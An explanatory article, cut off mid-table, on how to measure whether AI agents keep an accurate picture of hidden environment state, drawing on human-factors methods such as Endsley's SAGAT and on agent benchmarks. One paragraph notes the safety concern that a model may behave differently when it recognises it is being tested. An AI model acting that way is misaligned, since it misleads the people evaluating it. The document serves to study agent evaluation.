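# Measuring whether AI agents keep an accurate picture of what they cannot see

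## Situation awareness and the problem of hidden state

Situation awareness is a person's up-to-date knowledge of what is going on around them during a task, what it means for the task and what is likely to happen next. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have measured it in pilots and air traffic controllers since the 1980s. Like these operators, an AI agent (a language model that issues commands and reads the results in a loop) sees only a small part of its surroundings at any moment. It must remember or infer the rest, or go back and look.

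In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost a folder of files because of a gap of this sort. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), Gupta had asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent's command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent issued a series of move commands as if the subfolder existed. On Windows, moving a file to a destination that does not exist renames the file instead, so each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last remained. When Gupta asked the agent to undo the moves, it tried to recover the files from a folder that had never existed. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* gives the same outline,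 and both accounts rest on Gupta's own report. Gupta attributed the loss to the agent's failure to check that the subfolder existed after running the command to create it.

### The agent loop and what it leaves out of sight

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how such an agent runs, using OpenAI's Codex as the example. A program around the model (the harness) sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list a folder. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model stops calling tools. Codex keeps each request self-contained, so it resends the accumulated transcript every time, and that transcript is the agent's memory of the task.

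At the start of a session, Codex gives the model its permissions and instructions, the working directory and the type of command shell. Everything else about the machine enters the transcript only when a command fetches it, and each output describes the machine at the moment the command ran. A folder listing from step 5 is still in the prompt at step 50, word for word, with nothing to mark it as old. For an agent, hidden state therefore means every fact about the environment that matters to the task and is not in the latest observation, including facts that appear earlier in the transcript.

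The length of the transcript adds a further problem. A model's context window limits how much text it can process in one call, and Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the transcript grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step known as compaction, and the agent works from that version from then on.

### Endsley's three levels

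American fighter pilots talked about situation awareness before researchers studied it. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, gave the term its standard definition in 1988: perceiving the elements of the surroundings within a span of time and space, understanding what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. Endsley objected that existing theories of decision making dealt with static choices, such as which apartment to rent. A pilot or plant operator makes many decisions in quick succession, and each depends on a picture that keeps going out of date. Even a well-trained operator will make wrong decisions if that picture is wrong. Endsley's example was the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an airliner in 1988. In Endsley's reading, the crew's error was taking the aircraft for hostile, and the choice to warn it and then fire followed from that.

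The three parts of the definition are the three levels of Endsley's model. In the table, the pilot's column follows Endsley's examples, and the agent's column applies the levels to Gupta's files.

| Level | Fighter pilot | Software agent moving files |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Sees three enemy aircraft and their positions | Registers that the new folder does not exist |
| 2. Comprehension | Works out from their spacing and location what they are trying to do | Understands that a move command will now rename a file |
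| 3. Projection | Expects an attack of a particular kind | Expects that moving twelve files in a row will leave one |

A person or agent can succeed at one level and fail at another. Endsley observed that a novice may take in the same elements as an expert but fail to put them together. Likewise, an agent could correctly answer that the folder is missing and then lose the files because it does not connect the missing folder with what the move command will do.

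Endsley also developed the standard instrument for measuring situation awareness in people, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). According to the summary in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), researchers freeze the task, blank the display and question the operator on each level of situation awareness.

### Belief and ideal belief

To say that an agent's picture is wrong, a tester needs a standard for what the picture should have been. The usual formal tool is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, use to define the environments in which language-model agents work. The environment has a true state $s$, covering every file, record and page. The agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability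 $T(s' \mid s, a)$. ("Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and the action.) The agent then receives an observation $o$ with probability $O(o \mid s', a)$. It never receives $s$ itself. What it has is the history, which, leaving rewards aside, is

$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t).$$

The ideal belief assigns to every possible state its probability given that history:

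$$b(s) = P(s \mid h).$$

Nobody has to recompute it from the beginning at each step. After a new action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into the new one:

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

The sum predicts what the action will have done, and the factor in front corrects the prediction by what the agent then saw.

In the missing-folder example, suppose that a command to create a folder succeeds 99 times in 100, that a failure produces an error message 95 times in 100, and that a success produces a spurious error once in 1,000. Before the agent reads the output, the ideal belief is 99 percent that the folder exists. If an error message appears, that falls to about 9 percent, and an agent that still moves its files has misjudged evidence in its own transcript. If no message appears, the ideal belief rises to about 99.95 percent, but the folder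 is still missing in roughly one such case in 2,000. An agent that expects the folder to be there in that case is wrong about the world but has reasoned correctly.

The gap between the agent's belief and the ideal belief is separate from the gap between the ideal belief and the truth. Only the first reflects how well the agent used what it had seen. *Sparsity Is Necessary* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents with many tools, measures a model's quality by that first gap, expressed as a distance between the two beliefs, which are both probability distributions.

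The standard takes the history as given, so it does not measure whether the agent should have gathered a better one, for instance by listing the folder before moving anything into it. It also requires correct values for $T$ and $O$. A tester who wrote the simulator may know how often things change in it, but the agent usually has to guess from general experience. In many practical tests, the tester cannot work out an exact ideal belief and instead asks what a careful reader of the transcript would conclude.

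A tester also cannot read $b$ directly from an ordinary agent. According to *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), many language-model agents keep no explicit belief state and instead infer the state from the history each time they choose an action. Even agents with a separate memory tend to store conclusions ("the folder exists") without the uncertainty, a practice that *Belief Memory* (2026) criticises. In what follows, an agent's belief means whatever its answers or actions imply it takes to be true, with no claim about inner experience.

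### Four kinds of hidden fact

An agent must do different things to keep its beliefs accurate about different kinds of hidden facts, so a test that mixes these kinds will be hard to interpret.

Some facts have not changed since the agent saw them. For example, an agent reads at step 3 that a server listens on port 8081 and needs the port number at step 60. Unless compaction has removed the number, it is still in the transcript, and a wrong answer suggests that the agent had trouble finding it or carrying it forward.

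Other facts change because the agent changes them. If it inserts four lines near the top of a file, every line number it noted further down is off by four. The agent has to update its picture to reflect the effects of its own commands, and notice when a command had no effect. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical failure very close to Gupta's case, in which a shell command fails for lack of permission, the agent misses the error, and its next commands depend on a change that never took place. The paper also gives a physical counterpart, in which a robot's gripper drops a block at random and the robot fails to look again.

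An announcement may describe only an event, so the agent has to work out what is now true. For example, if the agent reads in an e-mail that all of Tuesday's appointments will start two hours later, it has to conclude that the 14:00 appointment is now at 16:00, and perhaps that it clashes with another. In a less obvious example from Codex, Bolin explains that the harness appends a message with the new directory when the working directory changes mid-conversation. The agent then has to infer that a relative path it used earlier may now lead to a different file, or to none.

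Silent changes give the agent no sign that anything is different. In *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026), the experimenters alter database records between episodes, and the agent starts the next episode with only its request, the tool documentation and its own stored memory. No changelog, version number, timestamp or error message reveals the change. A fair test must still give the agent some way to find out, so in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), the task instructions never mention the changes, but the tools return current values when the agent queries them.

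With the other three kinds, the transcript usually contains enough information to work out the hidden state. After a silent change, it contains a value that was once correct, and an agent that relies on that value holds a stale belief. Under the ideal belief, confidence in the value falls as time passes. If a record has a 1 percent chance of changing at each step and never changes back, an agent that read it 50 steps ago should be about 60 percent sure that the value still holds.

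In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters whether an agent sees a sign that something has changed. Their agent had to book a clinic appointment through a web portal, which showed the location of a session and then changed it while the agent was filling in the booking. The agent could still go back to the original page. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, succeeded on none of 16 tasks when the confirmation step showed nothing extra, on 2 of 16 when it showed a reminder to check and a link to the source, and on 15 of 16 when it also showed the current location. The change was identical in all three conditions, so the low scores came mostly from not having the new location in view and hardly at all from being unable to book correctly. More surprisingly, the reminder had little effect. The same model did re-check in a second task, which involved approving insurance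 claims after a silent change to the policy limit. It went back to the policy unprompted and got 10 out of 10. Both tasks ran in one synthetic workplace and the samples are small, but they show that a result on silent changes in one interface does not carry over to another.

### The other meaning of "situational awareness"

AI safety researchers use the similar term "situational awareness" for a different ability, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. *Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs* introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which tests whether a model can judge its influence on the world and whether it can tell if a text comes from its training, a test or real use. The worry behind the dataset is that a model could behave differently during a test if it recognises it as one. A later version has seven task categories and over 13,000 questions,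 according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025).

The literature uses "situational awareness" in both senses. Chen and colleagues define it as self-knowledge, but alongside SAD they list SA-Bench, which tests Endsley's levels of perception, comprehension and projection. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines the term as an accurate representation of the external environment together with anticipation of future states, and treats self-awareness separately. Readers of a "situational awareness score" should check which ability it measures, since neither implies the other. For example, an agent may know which model it is and that someone is testing it, and still be wrong about whether a folder exists.

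### Why task success is not enough

Grading only the finished task is simpler than also asking the agent what it believes, but it exposes a false belief only if the tester happens to choose a case where that belief changes the result. In the insurance task of Kadu and colleagues, the correct approval is the claim minus the deductible, capped at the current policy limit. Suppose the agent read a limit of 1,000 and the limit has since dropped to 850. On a claim of 900 with a deductible of 100, both limits lead to an approval of 800, so the agent gets full marks despite its stale belief. On a claim of 1,200 with the same deductible, the agent approves 1,000 when the correct amount is 850.

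Agents can also succeed without consulting the environment. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) reports that agents often produced the correct output on tasks from public datasets even after critical tools had been removed to make the tasks impossible. In a manual check of 100 such cases, 91 were answered without calling any of the required tools. One possible explanation is that the models had memorised the answers in training.

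An agent can also have an accurate picture of the state and still act wrongly. For example, one that knows the limit is 850 may apply it to the claim of 1,200 before subtracting the deductible, and approve 750. Wang and colleagues describe a database agent that deletes the backup before the data transfer is complete, a mistake in the order of steps that requires no false belief about where anything is. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), which tests what models infer about the knowledge of others and how they act on it, reports that agents sometimes completed physical tasks but held wrong beliefs afterwards, and sometimes answered questions about the state correctly but then planned badly. It recommends asking separate questions about the state and reporting the answers alongside the task outcome.

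## Choosing the hidden facts and recording the truth

A server or database contains thousands of facts, most of which don't affect the task. Human factors researchers choose which facts to ask people about using goal-directed task analysis. They identify a person's goals, then the decisions those goals require, then the facts needed for each decision. Debra Jones and Mica Endsley describe the procedure in a chapter of Hoffman's *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (2005).

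### From goals to facts

The analyst reads the manuals and job descriptions, then interviews experts one at a time about their goals. The analyst arranges their answers in a hierarchy, with one overall goal, usually three to six main goals under it, and subgoals below those. The hierarchy contains goals, such as staying on course, rather than tasks, such as filling in a report, because tasks change whenever the equipment does.

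Under each goal, the analyst lists the decisions the expert has to make, worded as questions. Most yes-or-no questions do not count as decisions, and a question that asks for a single piece of information belongs with the facts.

The analyst then works out which facts each decision needs at each of Endsley's three levels. Experts tend to name raw data such as altitude (Level 1), so the analyst asks what they use it for and learns that a pilot compares it with the assigned altitude and the terrain (Level 2). If an expert starts from a broad judgement, such as the enemy's strength, the analyst asks what goes into it. The levels help the analyst find gaps, and some facts fit more than one level. For example, the distance between two aircraft is Level 2 when it is the current distance and Level 3 when it is projected along their paths.

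The experts review the draft, the analyst revises it after each round of interviews, and a larger group checks the final version. The analyst can also watch experienced people at work. If they look up something that they wouldn't need according to the chart, the chart is probably incomplete.

Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, give a full worked example based on interviews with eight controllers. One branch of their analysis starts with flight safety, narrows to avoiding conflicts and then to separating aircraft, and ends with the question of whether two aircraft are far enough apart vertically. To answer it, a controller needs to know each aircraft's altitude and rate of climb (Level 1), the vertical distance between them now (Level 2) and what that distance will be further along their routes (Level 3). The analysis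 leaves out static knowledge, such as rules and procedures.

Endsley and Rodgers also warn that a controller can make serious errors after losing track of facts that seemed secondary at the time. They cite a near-collision in which a controller knew that two airliners might conflict, became absorbed in other tasks and stopped monitoring them. One pilot's evasive manoeuvre injured 24 people. A query set that covers only the next decision would miss such lapses.

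### A bank of 91 questions

Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, used the method to write questions for a flight simulation. (This Endsley is Tristan, not Mica.) The 31 participants had to do several tasks at the same time: watch gauges and warning lights, steer when the autopilot failed, retune radios and keep two fuel tanks within limits. The 24-minute session stopped twelve times, at random intervals of 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. Each time, the displays went blank and the participant answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six per level, drawn at random from a bank of 91.

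The fuel system shows how the levels build on each other. At Level 1, the participant had to say whether a certain pump was on. At Level 2, they had to say whether the fuel in a tank was rising, which depends on all the pumps connected to it. At Level 3, they had to say whether the tank would break its limit within 30 seconds if nobody changed the pumps.

The bank also has weaknesses. Participants averaged 4.87 correct answers out of six, and guessing would give three, so the scores had little room to vary. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions probably made the measure noisier. They say they stopped at six per level because a longer questionnaire would also have tested longer-term memory. Some of the sorting is debatable. Whether a radio session will begin in the next 30 seconds counts as Level 2, although it concerns the future, and a question about the participant's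 own call sign looks like static knowledge.

Other studies have used fewer questions. In *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness?*, Jonsson, Brulin and colleagues (2021) asked intensive care teams 13 questions in one simulated case and 26 in another, some of them with free-text answers. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked trainees in a flight simulator 38 questions, spread over six freezes.

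### An agent migrating services

For an AI agent, the documents to read are the task prompt, the tool descriptions and any written procedures, and the experts are engineers who have done the job by hand. Instead of watching people work, the tester can read transcripts of successful runs and check that every look-up command corresponds to a fact on the chart. Jones and Endsley list everything a person would ideally like to know, whether or not any equipment can supply it, so for a fair test the tester also has to mark which of those facts the agent can get with its tools.

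Suppose an agent has to move three services (billing, mail and search) from a server called "old" to two new servers, "north" and "south", and then shut down the old server. The user has set two rules: leave at least 20 GB free on each new server, and copy billing's data only during its nightly maintenance window. By step 60, the agent has moved mail to north and search to south. The tester pauses the run before the agent moves billing.

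The goal is to retire `old` without losing data or interrupting a service. Open decisions include where to put billing, when to copy its data, and whether anything on `old` is still needed. The table lists twelve facts relevant to these decisions, with step numbers in brackets.

| No. | Level | Kind of fact | Sample query | How it came about | True answer at step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Unchanged | Which port does billing listen on? | Agent read it in the settings (3) | 8081 |
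| 2 | 2 | Unchanged | Which other services need billing to be running? | Mail's settings call billing; search's do not (5) | Mail |
| 3 | 3 | Unchanged | How long will it take to copy billing's data? | Data is 30 GB (6); mail's 25 GB took 25 minutes (22) | 30 minutes |
| 4 | 1 | Changed by agent | Is billing on old running or stopped? | Stop command returned a permission error (41) | Running |
| 5 | 2 | Changed by agent | How many gigabytes can the agent add to north within the user's rules? | 80 GB free (10); agent copied 25 GB of mail there (22) | 35 GB |
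| 6 | 3 | Changed by agent | If nobody intervenes, what will the clean-up job on old delete at 05:00? | Agent set it to empty the folder holding mail's export (20), then saved the only backup of billing's settings there (38) | Mail's export and billing's backup |
| 7 | 1 | Announced event | Which firewall profile is active on north, open or strict? | Open (9); a notice reported a switch to the other profile (52) | Strict |
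| 8 | 2 | Announced event | Which scheduled jobs, if any, start during billing's window? | Window 02:00–03:00, backup at 03:15 (13); a notice moved all windows one hour later (48) | The backup |
| 9 | 3 | Announced event | What is the latest time the copy can start and still finish in the window? | Follows from the new window and the copying time | 03:30 |
| 10 | 1 | Silent change | Which database do billing's settings name? | Agent read db1 (12); a colleague changed it (45) | db2 |
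| 11 | 2 | Silent change | Which new servers have room for billing's data? | South had 60 GB free (33); another team filled 45 GB (50) | North only |
| 12 | 3 | Silent change | If search crashes tonight, on which server will it restart? | Agent read south (16); a colleague changed it (55) | Old |

Each combination of level and kind appears once, so that a weakness with silent changes, for example, is not mistaken for a weakness at Level 3. A real test would need several facts for each combination. The tester should also record which facts depend on others. An agent that gets the latest starting time wrong may have missed the notice about the window, misjudged the copying time or subtracted incorrectly. Its answers about the backup and the copying time help the tester work out which mistake it made.

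### What makes a good query

A query needs one answer that the tester can check. "Which services would fail if old were switched off?" has two defensible answers, because mail would keep running on north but fail whenever it called billing. Queries about the future also need a condition, such as that the pumps stay unchanged in the flight simulation. Without one, the agent's next command could make a correct forecast false.

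The answer should also affect a decision the agent has yet to make. One can check this by imagining a different value and asking whether the right action would change. For example, if billing had stopped on old, the agent could start it on north without running two copies at once. If the restart setting for search still named south, old would be safer to switch off.

A query is not useful if the agent can answer it without having followed the task. Most models would guess 443 as the port of a secure website, and even 8081 is so common that a real test should use an arbitrary number instead. The tester can put each query to a fresh copy of the model with no transcript, and to another copy that sees only the latest output. If either copy does clearly better than chance, the query needs replacing.

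The wording of one query can also reveal the answer to another. If the query about copying time were "How long will it take to copy billing's data to north?", it would suggest that north has room. The word "still" in "Is billing still running on old?" hints that something may have gone wrong, which might make an agent that had missed the permission error reconsider.

### Recording the truth

The tester needs the true value of each fact at the moment of the pause. In a simulator, the log may already contain it. On real or virtual servers, a script outside the agent's view can save the settings files, the list of running processes, the free disk space and the schedule. The script must not leave traces the agent could find later. For a projection, the tester can copy the servers, run the copies past 05:00 and see what the clean-up job deletes.

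Ready-made answer keys can become wrong when a tester changes the environment. *When Nothing Announces the Change* builds on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that comes with tasks and answers. After altering the apps' databases, the experimenters had to recompute and audit the answers for all 3,608 versions.

To determine what the agent could have known, the tester needs a program that replays the history as well as a record of the truth. The program starts from what the agent first read and applies each visible command result and notice in order. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) uses a file system in which such a replay always recovers the true state. In the migration example, the replay gives the correct value for the firewall, "strict", but an outdated one for the database, "db1". An agent that answers "db1" therefore has an outdated picture without having misread anything.

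Sometimes the available observations support only a partial answer. *SpatialToM* (2026), which tests what models infer about an observer's beliefs, bases the correct belief on what the observer saw when an object was moved. An observer who saw the object leave and could follow it to its destination should believe it is in the new location. One who saw it leave but not arrive should know only that it has moved. One who missed the move and saw nothing afterwards should believe it is still in its original location. One who missed the move but later saw a similar object elsewhere should be uncertain. A tester who records only true locations would mark several of these reasonable beliefs as errors, so the answer key needs entries such as "moved, location unknown".

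### When no simulator exists

Building a realistic environment can take a long time. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) reports that AppWorld's engine and tasks took 14 months to write and came to about 100,000 lines of code. The paper describes an alternative, developed at PayPal, that has no working database. A written scenario states the user's goal and the starting facts, such as an account balance. One language model simulates the tools' outputs. Another, the state tracker, reads the whole conversation after each tool call and infers what the database would now contain, a record called the proxy state. The tracker changes a field only if the tool's output reports success. It works from the full history each time because updating its own last answer could let errors accumulate.

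Three human annotators checked 50 of the tracker's intermediate states and judged 92 percent correct by majority vote. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 81 and 97 percent. An error rate near 8 percent is a serious problem for a test of situation awareness, because when the tracker had a fact wrong, the tester would mark an agent wrong for a correct answer.

Tracking errors also spread, because the simulated tools read from the proxy state. A mistake there can reappear in the next tool output as if it were true, and contradict what an agent correctly remembered. When Chuang and colleagues used a weaker model, GPT-4o, as the tracker, the share of runs in which a tool returned unsupported information rose from 1.33 to 3.61 percent. Removing facts from the scenario also raised this share.

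A tracker that works from the transcript also cannot detect silent changes, which leave no trace there, so the tester would have to enter them in the record by hand. A proxy state is therefore better suited to facts that the agent's own commands change, and even then people should check the fields that the queries cover.

### Making the hidden state change

The most direct way to create a stale belief is to change something while the agent is not looking. *Theory of Space* (2026) moves or turns objects after the agent has explored a room, and the migration example changes the database name. For an announced event, the script also sends the agent a notice that leaves out the new value, like the firewall notice or the notices about toggled file locks in *Computation, Not Memory*.

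Random changes stop an agent from benefiting from a pattern in the tester's script. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, built three small worlds, one with movable and lockable objects, one with tools that depend on each other, and one with a map whose connections change. They ran each world at low, medium and high rates of change, using paired random seeds so that different versions of their agent met comparable conditions. They also separated facts that depend on the agent's actions from facts that can change independently.

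If each hidden fact has a 1 percent chance of changing at every step, about 45 percent of the facts will have changed at least once after 60 steps. At 0.1 percent, about 6 percent will have changed, and the tester needs many runs to catch enough changes. At 10 percent, nearly all will have changed, and remembered values are of little use.

A tester can also change a rule without changing the visible objects. In *EvoBelief* (2026), an agent plays 40 episodes in a grid world with a locked door and three keys. The blue key opens the door for the first 20 episodes and the green key opens it for the last 20, but the agent isn't told about the switch. The red key, which matches the door, never works. An agent can see every key correctly and still mispredict what using one will do, so this kind of change mainly tests Level 3.

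Delayed effects test whether the agent keeps track of what it has set in motion. The flight simulation varied the load on working memory by having some failures cause others either 2 to 5 or 12 to 15 seconds later. The clean-up job in the migration example works the same way over a longer period. The agent schedules the job at step 20, then does something at step 38 that will cause the job to delete something important, and has until 05:00 to notice.

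### Matched runs in which nothing changes

If every fact in a test changes, an agent that always answers "changed" gets full marks. The tester therefore needs matched runs with the same task, model and budget in which the facts stay as they were. *When Nothing Announces the Change* pairs them task by task and compares accuracy before and after the point of change, $A_{\text{pre}}$ and $A_{\text{post}}$:

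$$D = (A_{\text{post}} - A_{\text{pre}})_{\text{changed}} - (A_{\text{post}} - A_{\text{pre}})_{\text{unchanged}}.$$

The second bracket removes any effect that would have occurred anyway, such as the agent improving with practice. For agents that reused remembered answers without checking them, accuracy fell from 0.834 to 0.184 when the databases changed, and $D$ was −0.648. Almost all of the drop therefore came from the change in the databases.

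The same benchmark has a third type of run, in which other records in the same apps change but the correct answer stays the same. These runs identify agents that detect an unrelated change and then treat all their earlier information as unreliable.

Matched runs also help show whether an agent went back to look. Suppose the tester copies the migration run just before step 45 and lets the colleague change the database name in only one copy. Until the agent rereads the settings or encounters an effect of the change, the change cannot affect its transcript. The agent is therefore as likely to answer "db1" in one copy as in the other, and the same is true of "db2". Each answer is correct in only one copy, and the agent can give only one answer per run, so its accuracy in the changed runs plus its accuracy in the unchanged runs cannot exceed 100 percent, apart from chance variation. Better reasoning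 cannot raise that limit, so a total well above it means that the agent has obtained new evidence.

### How long a run must be

In *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), agents explore unfamiliar environments to discover hidden rules, such as how each letter on a grid affects the score. A standard run takes more than 60 tool calls and 35,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), and the heaviest setting averages over 400 calls and 200,000 tokens. By the paper's count, the earlier benchmark τ-bench averaged 8 calls and 5,700 tokens. These were long tests for 2025 models, and current agents may be able to handle longer ones.

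When Luo and colleagues raised the number of hidden rules on the grid from one to five, the normalised score of one model, GLM-4.5, fell from 34.4 to 5.6 out of 100. They attribute the fall mainly to the longer horizon. However, the agent also had more rules to discover and tell apart, so the experiment does not separate the effect of length from the effect of having more to remember. To isolate length, a tester could keep the set of facts fixed and add unrelated work between the agent reading a fact and being asked about it.

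That gap matters more than the total number of steps. In the migration example, the pause came 57 steps after the agent read billing's port but only 8 steps after it read the firewall notice, so one 60-step run includes both a long and a short test of memory. The tester should record each gap in steps and in tokens, and whether the original text was still in the prompt. *UltraHorizon* discards the earliest messages once there are more than 200, after which an agent can recover an early fact only from its notes or by looking again. A test of what survives compaction needs a run long enough to trigger it.

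## Pausing the agent and asking

After choosing the hidden facts and recording the true answers, the tester needs to find out what the agent believes at a given moment. To find out what a person believes, researchers usually use a freeze probe such as Endsley's SAGAT.

### A SAGAT session

Endsley sets out the procedure in a chapter of Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). Operators first practise on trials with frequent halts. In the test itself, the simulator freezes at a random moment and the screens go blank. The operator answers a random selection of questions, guessing when unsure. The simulation resumes after a set time, even if the operator hasn't finished.

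Freezes come at random times because people would otherwise learn which events tend to precede one and prepare for it. The questions vary for a similar reason. A pilot who knows a fuel question is coming will watch the fuel gauge more closely, and may seem more aware after only shifting attention from something else. Endsley also keeps questions that seem unimportant at the time, because a pilot asked only about urgent matters could infer from the questions where to look when the displays came back.

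*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) recommends waiting at least 3 minutes before the first freeze and leaving 3 to 6 minutes between freezes. Each freeze should have about 10 to 15 questions and last no more than 2 minutes. Many studies depart from this. For example, Smith and colleagues asked more questions at shorter intervals. Zhou and colleagues froze their simulator for up to 5 minutes at six preset points, each at the end of an exercise. They tested trainees in two flights, so by the second the trainees could have known when to expect questions.

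### How well it works with people

Most of the evidence comes from Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies. Its main measure is sensitivity, the percentage of studies in which a technique detected a difference that the researchers had reason to expect, such as one between experts and novices. SAGAT's sensitivity was 85.5 percent across 152 studies, and 94 percent across the 64 that used it as intended, with real freezes, separate analysis of each level or query, and enough participants. Asking questions during the task without a freeze had a sensitivity of 73 percent. SPAM, one such method, leaves the displays visible and lets the operator postpone answering. Its sensitivity was 64 percent, and it harmed performance or increased workload in 6 of the 15 studies that tested for these effects, while SAGAT did so in none of 11.

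Moens and colleagues reviewed 14 systematic reviews, together covering at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. They conclude that SAGAT is the best validated of these tools, but note that all the evidence they found for its validity comes from Endsley's own reviews. Relying on one author is less worrying here because her reviews draw on more than 200 studies by many different researchers.

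The way Endsley combined the studies is a bigger problem. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) examines the part of the meta-analysis that relates situation awareness to performance. Endsley gave a paper the top score if at least one of its correlations was statistically significant, and left the non-significant ones out of the average. Including all 241 reported correlations lowered the average from 0.46 to 0.29. The scoring rule is also very lenient. In a study of 24 people where the true correlation is 0.29, a single test is significant about 41 percent of the time, but at least one of three independent tests is significant about 79 percent of the time.

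Bakdash and colleagues did not examine sensitivity in detail, but they say Endsley scored it by the same "at least one" rule. If so, the 94 percent means that nearly all the well-run studies found some expected difference, and it is little guide to how often SAGAT would detect any particular one. They also object that Endsley, in tallying harmful effects, treats a non-significant result as evidence of no effect.

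That objection also applies to an experiment in Endsley's 1995 chapter. Six former fighter pilots flew 90 simulated missions. In a third of them, the pilots knew there would be no freeze. In the rest, they knew there might be one, and half of those missions did include a freeze. Neither the freeze nor the expectation of it had a significant effect on how many aircraft the pilots shot down or how often they were shot down. With only six pilots, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

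Other reviewers have reservations about the method itself. *Situation Awareness Measurement* (Salmon, Stanton and colleagues) reviewed 17 measures and criticised freeze probes for intruding on the task and requiring a simulator. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) warns that a freeze probe may test memory instead of awareness, because a pilot may be using information that is hard to recall once the screen is blank. Moens and colleagues note that a question may remind people of something they were not thinking about. They also found complaints from participants about the disruption, and little evidence on whether SAGAT gives consistent results.

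### Branching the run

An agent has an advantage over a pilot as a test subject, because the tester can copy its run and question the copy. Since a harness like Codex's resends the whole transcript at every step, a branch can be as simple as that transcript with one more message at the end. The procedure is as follows:

1. Save the run after a tool result has arrived and before the model responds to it. The save should contain everything the model would receive next, including its instructions and tool descriptions, along with the model version, its settings and any memory files. If the agent will use tools in the branch, save the environment too.
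2. Make a copy of the save, which becomes the branch.
3. Append the query to the branch, with an instruction on how to answer.
4. Record the answer, any visible reasoning and any attempted tool calls, next to the true value at that step.
5. Discard the branch and its copy of the environment.
6. Continue the original run from the save, with no trace of the question.

If the harness saves every step, the tester can ask the questions after the run instead of during it, as long as the same model is still available and the branch shows the date and time of the original step.

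*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses a similar separation. The model chooses its actions in some passes and, in separate ones, answers questions about where it is on a grid, whether it has a key and whether a door is open.

Saved states also make it possible to compare agents. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) takes 1,376 states from household tasks that a hand-coded expert program had solved, and edits some of what the agent sees so that the correct next action changes. Every agent receives the same 6,494 prompts and responds to each one eight times. The protocol takes 15 to 40 minutes per agent on one graphics processor. However, the histories come from the expert, and an agent that explores badly on its own might never have reached those states. A tester who wants to know how well an agent keeps track of its own work therefore needs to branch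 that agent's own runs.

Branching solves several of the problems with human subjects. The original run continues without the question, so the question can't interrupt the agent there or draw its attention to a fact it had neglected. The agent does not get tired, and it cannot prepare for the next question because it has no record of the last one. The tester can also ask the same question many times from the same state, whereas a person would remember being asked before.

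Within the branch, the question can still reveal information or prompt the agent to work out something it had not considered. The agent may also recognise that it is being tested. Branching also doesn't fix a badly chosen question.

### Choosing how to ask

SAGAT hides the displays so that operators cannot read the answers off them. An agent's transcript is both its display and its memory, so hiding all of it would leave a model that knows nothing about the task. The best default is to show the agent exactly what it would have had for its next action. A simple question, such as which port billing uses in the migration example, may then test little more than whether the agent can search text. To find out whether the agent has carried the fact forward, the tester can remove the original tool output from the branch. If the agent still gives the right port, and the number is too unusual to guess,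 it must have found the number in its later notes, commands or reasoning.

Asking the question with the agent's tools turned off tests what it already knows, while leaving them on tests whether it can find out. In the migration example, billing's database changes silently, so an agent that has not reread the settings will probably answer "db1", the old value, if it has no tools. If it then answers "db2" with tools, the correct value was available but the agent hadn't fetched it. If it answers "db1" in both conditions, its tool calls will show whether it looked in the wrong place or didn't look at all. A correct answer with tools does not show that the agent would have checked unprompted, since the question gave it a reason to.

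Leaving the tools on also requires a working copy of the environment. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tests agents on static snapshots, and some agents, when given a question they could not answer, tried to search elsewhere. The benchmark could not carry out the search, so it could not show whether they would eventually have admitted that they didn't know. When the tools are meant to be off, it is better to leave their descriptions in the prompt and refuse any calls, because deleting the descriptions would change what the agent sees. The tester should still record the attempted calls, because an agent that tries to open the settings file before answering is evidently not certain of "db1".

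An immediate answer is closer to what the agent already had in mind, because reasoning first gives it a chance to work the answer out. But Level 2 and Level 3 queries partly test whether the agent can work things out. For example, to give the latest time the copying can start, the agent has to subtract the copying time from the end of the maintenance window. A sensible default is to allow as much reasoning as the agent gets before an ordinary action, and to repeat some queries with immediate answers for comparison.

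The format of the answer also matters:

| Format | Example | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|---|
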